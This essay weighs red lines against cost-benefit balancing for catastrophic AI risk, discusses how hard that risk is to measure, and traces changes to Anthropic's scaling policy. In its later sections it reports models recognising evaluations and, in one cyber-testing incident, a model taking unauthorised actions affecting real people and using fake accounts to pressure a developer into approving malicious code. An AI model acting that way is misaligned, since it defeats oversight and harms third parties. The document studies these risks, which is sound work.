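A limit on total risk can also avoid deadlock if a second instruction says to take the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe when every option is above the limit. The objection therefore works only against a badly drafted rule. It does show that "never risk a catastrophe" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the risk of doing nothing counts.

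### Which axioms the two rules break

Economists usually judge whether preferences are rational by the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their proof in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if they gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the usual modern version, the conditions are that:

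- a person can rank any two options;
- the rankings don't run in circles;
- adding the same alternative to two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't reverse the preference between them (independence);
- no outcome is so much better or worse than the others that probabilities can't make up the difference (continuity).

Continuity can be stated more exactly. Let A be a world in which AI cures most diseases, B the world as it is today, and C a catastrophe. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then:

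**For some probability *p* between 0 and 1, B is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of A and chance 1 − *p* of C.**

Someone who gives lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe denies this. However close *p* is to 1, they prefer the world as it is.

They can still satisfy all the other conditions. In *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954), the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, each option has a list of numbers instead of one. A person compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. In Smith's version of the headache example, a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), so any number of headaches ranks above a death. A drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone has a first number of −0.0000001, so it still ranks below any number of headaches.

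Lexical priority is therefore unusual, but it isn't inconsistent. The familiar arguments that irrational people will accept a series of trades that leaves them poorer mostly concern circular preferences and failures of independence. People cross busy roads to save small amounts of money, which suggests that they don't give lexical priority to their own survival, but this doesn't prove that someone who did would be irrational. The real objection is practical, because lexical priority would have a company give up 4,900 lives to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk.

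A fixed limit is more sensible in practice but breaks more of the axioms. It violates continuity because a tiny increase in risk at the limit can outweigh any benefit. It can also violate independence. Suppose a company thinks a model is equally likely to carry no risk or a risk of 1.5 in 10,000, and a free test would reveal which. Without the test, its estimate is the average, 0.75 in 10,000, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits release. If the test shows the higher risk, the limit forbids release. A company that wants to release as many useful models as the limit allows would therefore do better not to run the test.

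Blau described this problem in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), an article about probability limits in industrial planning. A company that weighed benefits against harms, giving both finite values, would never expect free information to leave it worse off. A probability limit still makes clear what is allowed at any given moment, but whoever sets it must also decide which tests are compulsory.

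### Limiting the risk to each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that moral rules protect individuals, so what matters is the chance of wronging each particular person. On this view, shooting both skiers is acceptable, whether with one bullet or two, because neither has more than an 8% chance of being killed while innocent.

Huemer answers with a soldier who could end a just war, and save many more lives than it would cost, in any of three ways. Killing enemy fighters wrongs nobody, but killing civilians does, and the limit is a 10% chance of wronging any one person. The soldier can:

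- shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian;
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, who have a 10% chance of all being civilians and a 90% chance of all being fighters;
- have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians.

The first option is clearly the least bad, but it is the only one the rule forbids. Each person in the ten cities faces just a 10% chance of death, so the rule allows the soldier to kill a million of them.

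This objection is decisive for AI. A catastrophe that kills 10 million people kills about 1 in 800 of the world's population. Suppose no company may expose anyone to more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of death (an invented limit), and everyone is equally likely to be among the victims. A company could then accept an 8 in 10,000 yearly chance of the catastrophe. It could also release a model certain to kill 8,000 random people every year. A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die at once, and that number is the main reason for treating catastrophes differently from other harms.

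The reply also fails when the same people face one risk after another, a point made by Huemer and by Jackson and Smith. Huemer thinks such cases are fairly rare, but they are normal with frontier AI, because each new model puts much the same population at risk as the last one did.

### A risk budget across releases

Patrick Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) offers a different reply, which Huemer reconstructs as a limit on sequences of acts. A person may shoot either skier, but may not then shoot the other. The shots are no longer independent, because the first uses up some of the risk the rule allows.

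Huemer objects that such a limit would force the courts to close. Suppose the acceptable chance of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and juries convict only if the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions at that level of doubt, the chance of at least one mistake would still be above 99.99%. If the limit covers everyone's acts, each new trial has to meet a higher standard than the last. If it covers only a person's own acts, two members of the same jury may need different standards because one has served before. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, similarly finds it implausible that one person may not take a risk that another may, merely because the first has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

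These objections are much weaker for AI catastrophes than for trials. A large country will convict some innocent people whatever it does, so it cannot meet a limit on the cumulative chance of convicting even one. A developer makes far fewer major releases and can keep their total risk below a limit. It also seems reasonable to ask more of a company that already exposes the public to several dangerous models. People accept similar rules for pollution, where a factory that has used up its permit may not emit more, even if a cleaner neighbour still can.

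Tarsney prefers to judge each choice by itself, with no limit on the sequence as a whole. Someone who could shoot the skiers separately would then be making two choices, even if they used one bullet. But if the only options were to shoot both or neither, they would be making a single choice, and the rule would forbid shooting both. Tarsney admits that this is "extremely counterintuitive".

Tarsney also shows that permitting small risks can lead to permitting a very large one. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, and it is hard to see why one person may not do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 99.996%. A limit on the total risk stops this sequence early, which a limit on the risk of each act never does.

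A risk budget also lets a company use benefits to decide which models to release. Suppose a company may create a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and has four models to choose from. Model A would use 80% of this budget and save 5,000 lives, B would use 50% and save 4,000, C would use 40% and save 3,000, and D would use 10% and save 500. If the risks and benefits add up, the best choice is to release B, C and D, which together use the whole budget and save 7,500 lives. Model A would save the most lives by itself, but it would use so much of the budget that only D could be released with it. The company also has a reason to make every model safer, because reducing one model's risk leaves more of the budget for others.

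Someone has to decide what period and which companies the budget covers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, used in full, allows about a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century. If each of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had such a budget, and their risks were independent, the total would be about 20 in 10,000 a year. A company could also evade its limit by splitting in two. These problems make a budget hard to administer but not contradictory, and they are a reason to have a regulator divide up the total.

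### Limits on probability in finance and engineering

Investors and engineers have used rules like this for decades. In *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), the economist A. D. Roy considered investors whose main concern is to avoid disaster, such as losing a tenth of their savings. Let *d* be the return that counts as a disaster, μ the average return and σ the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. An investor who knows only μ and σ can't calculate the chance of disaster, but, as long as μ is above *d*, it can't exceed:

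**σ² ÷ (μ − *d*)²**

Roy's investor chooses the assets with the lowest upper limit on the chance of disaster. Suppose disaster means a return of −10% or worse. A fund with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5% has at most an 11% chance of disaster, while one with an average of 12% and a standard deviation of 11% has at most a 25% chance. The investor picks the first fund, although its average return is lower.

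Roy's rule, like lexical priority, minimises a risk. It works fairly well for investors because higher average returns also make disaster less likely. But a cure for cancer would not prevent a cyberattack, so the same approach would ignore most of AI's benefits.

Lester Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955) is closer to a red line. Telser's investor first fixes an acceptable chance of disaster, then looks for the highest expected return that keeps within it. Operations researchers call this kind of limit a chance constraint. In a 1958 article, Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds used one to plan the production of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The refinery had to meet demand with a high probability and kept costs as low as it could within that requirement. For AI, the rule would be:

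**Choose the set of models with the highest expected benefit, provided that the total chance of catastrophe is no more than *t*.**

These methods show that people can make decisions without a rate of exchange between disaster and benefit, but they don't show that refusing one is wise. Banks have learned about some of the drawbacks. Value at risk, a common measure in banking, is the smallest loss that a bank has no more than a given chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. At that level, a loan with a 4% chance of default has a value at risk of zero. Two such loans with independent risks have a 7.84% chance of at least one default, so their combined value at risk is above zero. This is the same problem as with the two skiers. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner et al., 1999) argues that a good measure should never make a combination look riskier than the sum of its parts.

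Value at risk also doesn't measure how large losses are beyond the cutoff. International banking regulators have since replaced it in their market risk rules with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. A limit on the chance of AI catastrophe has the same flaw. If "catastrophe" means any event that kills at least 10 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million counts the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Regulators could partly fix this by setting stricter limits for worse outcomes.

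### When catastrophe dominates balancing

Balancing can also let catastrophe decide everything. In an invented example, a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths, and each disaster ten times as large is only five times less likely. The chance of killing 100,000 people is then 1 in 500, which adds 200 expected deaths, and a 1 in 2,500 chance of killing a million adds 400. Each step adds twice as much as the one before, so the least likely disasters dominate the total. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If the losses have no upper limit, the expected harm is infinite.

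Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) found this problem in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In economists' standard formulas, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman combined this assumption with a fat-tailed chance that climate change would leave people with almost nothing. In the result, which he called the dismal theorem, the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite, so people today should give up nearly everything to provide it.

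Weitzman didn't recommend such a sacrifice. The result disappears if there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst puts that limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions about the tail of the probability distribution and the value of consumption when it is near zero. The same assumptions imply that people should spend almost everything they own to avoid minute risks of other disasters, such as an asteroid strike.

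If only people alive today count, the harm from AI is limited to about 8 billion deaths, which is why Jones's calculations gave finite answers. But if future generations count equally, Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives has almost the same effect as an infinite loss. A model that saved 5,000 lives would fail the test if it raised the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 2 trillion. A company that balanced this way would behave almost exactly like one that gave lexical priority to avoiding extinction. But it could also accept terrible risks for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

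The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard ways to stop very small chances from dominating decisions. One is to ignore them, which brings back the problem of the poisoned pills. The other is to cap utility, so that additional benefits eventually count for almost nothing. That seems odd when the benefit is saving lives, since a person's life doesn't matter less because a doctor has already saved others. But people who reject both options and let tiny chances of huge outcomes dominate will sometimes give up something of value to avoid information, a fault that also affects fixed limits.

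If utility is capped, balancing itself limits how much risk is acceptable, which its supporters may not expect. If no benefit can be worth more than *b* and a catastrophe has disutility *d*, then no benefit can justify a risk of catastrophe above *b* ÷ *d*. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person has a disutility of 1,000, so no number of lives saved could justify more than a 10% chance of killing an innocent person. The 7.1% risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept for infinite wealth is the same kind of limit.

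Someone who weighs risks against benefits, but caps the value of those benefits, therefore has a red line too. They derive its level from their values, satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and can still weigh risks below the line against benefits.

### Why 1 in 10,000?

Zero tolerance for any chance of catastrophe fails because it makes benefits irrelevant to almost every decision. A limit on the chance from each release depends too much on how companies divide up their products. A limit on the total chance avoids both problems if companies specify which models and what period it covers. They can apply this limit without contradiction, even though it conflicts with the independence axiom, but they still need to justify the level they choose.

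Tarsney derives a probability threshold from an uncontroversial principle. One option is clearly better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney imagines someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. Suppose that keeping a promise matters infinitely more than enjoying the game, and breaking one is infinitely worse than missing it. By this principle, the person must go and paint if the chance that they made the promise is at least 50%. Below that, the principle doesn't determine what they should do. Tarsney accepts that a 50% threshold is far too lenient for serious wrongs such as punishing the innocent, and it would be absurd for a catastrophe.

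Capped benefits give stricter limits, but Jones's 7.1% is still hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000. To justify the lower figure, supporters of strict limits need further reasons, such as the victims' lack of consent or developers' tendency to exaggerate benefits. Both reasons are plausible, but neither determines a specific limit.

Some arbitrariness is harmless. Nobody can explain why a speed limit should be 50 kilometres an hour and not 51, but there are good reasons to have a limit and not to set it at 150. Regulators in some industries use bands of tolerable risk instead of a sharp boundary. A limit on AI risk could be similarly rough, provided its supporters can explain why it shouldn't be ten times higher or lower.

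Huemer would drop absolute limits. If committing a wrong for certain has weight *W*, a chance *p* of committing it has weight *p* × *W*, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. *W* can be very large, so someone could follow Huemer and still refuse to release almost any dangerous model. They would have to say how many lives a model must save before they would release it, whereas a supporter of a red line has to say how much risk is too much. Both answers depend on the value of what people would gain and lose. Someone who sets a red line has to judge that value before the models are built.

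## Whether catastrophic risk can be measured well enough for either rule

Both rules depend on an estimate of residual risk that nobody can yet make well. Under either rule, a bad enough estimate can lead a developer to approve a model it should have stopped, but the two rules fail in different ways.

### Why companies test abilities instead

Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would stop a plane from landing safely should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. Engineers calculate that chance instead of measuring it in flight. They break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the results. Jackson and colleagues trace this method to a study of nuclear reactors that US regulators published in 1975.

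The method needs a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail. Engineers can draw one up for a reactor, but a general-purpose model has no such list, because people keep finding new uses for it. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Experience can't establish that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. It would take about 30,000 years without one to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000. Smaller incidents are more common, but according to Jackson and colleagues, the records seldom show how much AI contributed to them.

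An analyst can still break an attack into steps, such as how many people try, how many get past the safeguards, how many of those succeed in making a weapon, and how many weapons kill on a given scale. Suppose multiplying four such estimates gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, but each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the true risk could be 81 times higher or lower, anywhere from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 800,000. Independent errors would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of a factor of about nine. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

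Companies therefore measure what their models can do. Koessler and colleagues place capability thresholds between training compute, which is easy to measure but a very poor guide to danger, and direct risk estimates, which would be the ideal guide but are still highly unreliable. Capability thresholds let companies make everyday decisions without estimating risk directly, but setting a threshold still depends on such an estimate, because someone has to judge which abilities would make a model too dangerous without safeguards. If that judgement is wrong, a company could keep to its threshold and still take far more risk than it intended.

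### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Even models' abilities have become hard to measure. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its RSP in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, because the tests are too unlike real weapons work.

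The most thorough attempt to settle the question was a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial. Active Site tested whether a beginner with this kind of help could do the work in a real laboratory.

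*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial that gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, including Google and YouTube. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

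This doesn't show that AI was useless, because there were so few successes that the standard 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. AI could have cut a beginner's chance of success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 more detailed comparisons, although the overall trend wasn't statistically significant. The comparisons aren't independent, since the same people took part in all 17, but they make some benefit from AI more likely than the main result suggests.

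By the time the results came out in February 2026, more powerful models were available. Anthropic gives this delay as a reason why long trials haven't resolved the ambiguity. Later evidence seems more worrying. In an October reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI improves people's performance. He also wrote that the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

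Even a clear trial result would leave the size of the risk uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful at wet lab work. They thought such a result would go with only a doubling in the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Most people who could make a dangerous virus don't want to, and those who do face other obstacles.

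### Models that recognise a test

Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is harder still to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for humans.

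The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

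Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. The estimated risk has fallen either way, but the actual risk has fallen only if training improved the models.

Outside reviewers have become less satisfied with Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage and found the evidence rigorous enough to support this. Part of the evidence was that the model often made clear errors on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work.

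A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a report on much stronger models. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

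A company can be right that its risk is low and still be unable to notice when that changes. Its risk estimate can also depend heavily on how it combines uncertain evidence, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each kind of evidence had a 1 in 4 chance of missing a misaligned model. If the four were independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be 1 in 256. If the same weakness affected all four, such as models recognising tests, the chance could be as high as 1 in 4. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

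It is also uncertain how well safeguards work. A commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests. Anyone who estimated the residual risk during those months would have counted on protection that was partly missing.

### How far experts disagree

With so little data, estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on who is asked. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups'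 estimates.

If the risk were spread evenly over the years, these figures would be about 4 in 10,000 a year for the experts and 0.5 in 10,000 for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate would exceed an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk from all AI, but the superforecasters' estimate would not.

The same disagreement affects balancing. With 8 billion people at risk, the two estimates amount to about 3 million and 400,000 expected deaths a year. If AI saved a million lives a year, balancing would favor stopping under the experts' estimate and continuing under the superforecasters'. If it saved 10 million, balancing would favor continuing under both. Poor estimates are therefore good enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision.

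Better evidence can narrow the range of risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the results of Active Site's trial and saw one another's predictions. They may simply have copied each other, but it is also easier to agree about a step that has been measured than about humanity's future.

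### Disputes about whether a model has crossed the line

A company that wants to release a valuable model despite a red line can still argue that the model is under the limit. Koessler and colleagues say that a fixed limit discourages companies from talking themselves into accepting more risk, but warn that it may also encourage them to produce artificially low risk estimates.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, shows how such a dispute can arise. In its public report in August, the company described a large speed-up from AI that had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor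 of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This didn't require dishonesty, because Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but the public didn't learn how close that estimate was to the threshold. When measurements are this rough, 1.97 is no different from 2 in practice, yet the policy attaches consequences only to the higher figure. A company will be tempted to describe such a result as below the threshold, especially if crossing it would be expensive.

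Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. In this case, few outsiders have the evidence they would need to reach one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 4 December that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

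Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks outside checks are premature while companies' claims remain "far too high-level and imprecise". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing this evidence would help with either rule.

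### Errors in both harm and benefit

Balancing needs a second estimate, which gives a company a second chance to be too optimistic. Suppose a company understates its model's risk by a factor of *f* and overstates the benefit by the same factor. Let *t* be the red line and *b* the break-even risk, at which true harm and true benefit are equal. Then:

**A red line lets through true risks of up to *f* × *t*, while simple balancing lets through true risks of up to *f*² × *b*.**

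In the earlier example, the limit was 1 in 10,000, and the break-even risk for a model that saved 5,000 lives was 5 in 10,000. If *f* is 3, the red line allows a true risk of up to 3 in 10,000, but balancing allows up to 45 in 10,000. Under balancing, the company could release a model that saved 5,000 lives a year and caused 45,000 expected deaths. Part of the difference arises because the red line started with a lower limit, but error in the benefit estimate alone triples the risk that balancing allows.

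Overestimating risk does more damage under a red line than under balancing. Suppose a model's true risk is 0.8 in 10,000, but the company estimates 1.6 in 10,000. A company with a red line withholds the model, which would have saved an expected 4,200 lives a year on net. A company that balances still releases it, because even the mistaken estimate of 1,600 expected deaths is well below the 5,000 lives saved.

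Honest balancing also handles uncertainty better, because it uses the average of the possible risks. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 in 10,000. The middle value is 1, but the average is 3.7, and balancing allows release. If the possibilities are instead 0.01, 1 and 100 in 10,000, the middle value is still 1, but the average is about 34, and balancing forbids release. A red line applied to the middle value would permit release in both cases. Whoever sets the red line can avoid this by applying it to the average or to a cautious upper estimate, but they have to specify which.

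Benefits are no easier to measure than harms. If high test scores exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner make a virus, they may also exaggerate how much it helps a medical researcher find a cure. Experts may get more out of a model than beginners do, so the two errors needn't be equal. But if a company discounts test scores when it estimates harm but not when it estimates benefit, both choices favour release.

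Poor estimates are a bigger problem for balancing than for red lines when the developer makes the estimates. A wrongly applied red line forfeits at most the benefits of the models it blocks, and the company can reverse the decision when it learns more, whereas a wrongly approved model can do far more harm than it could have done good. The difference is smaller if an independent body makes the estimates, or if the blocked model could have prevented a catastrophe.

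### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A company can either presume that the model has crossed the threshold until this is ruled out, or proceed until someone shows that the model is dangerous. Active Site's trial would lead to opposite decisions under the two approaches. It found no significant advantage from AI, so it didn't show that the model was dangerous, but its results were also consistent with AI nearly tripling a beginner's chance of success.

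In biology, Anthropic chose the cautious presumption. It introduced stronger protections in May 2025 and still uses them for models that it can't clearly place below the threshold. For automated research, by contrast, it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in use, although Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

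The cautious presumption gives companies a better incentive to investigate. A company that may proceed until someone shows harm benefits from running no trial, or one too small to detect anything, whereas a company that must rule out danger has a reason to pay for a large trial because a small one is of little use to it. But it also has a reason to design the trial so that the model looks harmless, so outsiders would still need to check the design.

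How strong the presumption should be depends on the costs of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. Treating the model as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and treating it as safe has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The first is lower, and caution is worthwhile, when:

***p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

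If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. This ratio fits measures such as better filters, which do fairly little harm if they prove unnecessary. Halting development unnecessarily does much more harm. If missing the same danger is only four times as bad as an unnecessary halt, the threshold rises to 20%. A company could therefore reasonably add safeguards on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before halting development. Supporters of red lines can accept this calculation if someone makes it in advance and doesn't redo it whenever a new model looks attractive.

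The cautious presumption becomes less useful as tests lose their ability to rule out danger. Every new model then counts as having crossed the threshold, whether or not it is dangerous. That is manageable if crossing the threshold only requires a filter, but if it requires a halt, the presumption amounts to a ban until someone invents a better test. The ambiguity also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade others that they needed to act, one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

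Either approach also needs someone to decide whether the company has met its burden of proof. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it could not require Anthropic to treat them as having crossed it.

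## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and the argument from competitors

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to pause if it couldn't rule out that a model needed stronger safeguards and couldn't provide them. Anthropic gave up this promise because of its competitors. The change is the best-documented case of a company replacing a red line with benefit balancing, because the old versions of the policy are public and Anthropic has explained its reasons.

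### How the exception for rivals grew

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions they required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic would then need security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to defeat, and it would not deploy the model until experts had tested it thoroughly and found no risk of catastrophe.

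Anthropic promised, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow these rules. It expected the rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It also recognised that more dangerous models would probably be more useful, perhaps even for preventing catastrophes, but this didn't change its promise to pause.

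Anthropic foresaw the argument from competitors and rejected it. It would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, because including those systems in the comparison could start a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from another company's language model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one too. The 2023 promise was therefore a limit on the company's own actions, like the one in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments.

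The pause commitment had one exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would then be accepting a danger from its own model to prevent a greater one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the exception in a footnote.

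The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't protect them from theft. During training, it would compare a new model's abilities with those of any existing model that needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had that security and had established that the security was sufficient.

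Anthropic wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it designed this version's safeguards. But once it had chosen them, a model's usefulness couldn't make up for a missing safeguard, so the rule was still a red line.

The wider exception, in footnote 17, applied if another developer had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk from its models "would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike the narrower exception, this one did not require the rival to be a bad actor, the catastrophe to be imminent, or Anthropic's model to help prevent it.

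Anthropic also didn't say how small the extra risk had to be, or promise to check. It inferred from a rival's recklessness that its own share of the risk would be small, which doesn't follow, because a second unprotected model could double the number of places where an attacker might get help. OpenAI's similar clause at least requires the company to judge first that weaker safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

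The limits for more advanced models were weaker still, because Anthropic never finished writing them. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, and version 2.2 still left the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update". Version 2.2 also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated thieves inside the company. Anthropic said so few employees could steal a model that they didn't significantly affect the risk. It put the ASL-3 protections into use the same month it released version 2.2.

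### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, describes the old policy as a commitment to make its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. That description makes the old commitment sound firmer than it was. As Williams and Freund point out, footnote 17 of the old policy made all its commitments conditional in principle.

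Version 3.0 removed the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became only a recommendation. Under the earlier policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement. Anthropic now explains in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risks.

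Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if its rivals have them or it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell whether its rivals are being careless, which it expects to happen often. Under version 2.2 it would have kept its safeguards in that situation, but under version 3.0 it has no duty to delay.

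The promises to delay are in Appendix A, which has kept the same structure since February. They cover only "highly capable" models, and only when Anthropic has a clear lead or lags behind rivals that are all safe. In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

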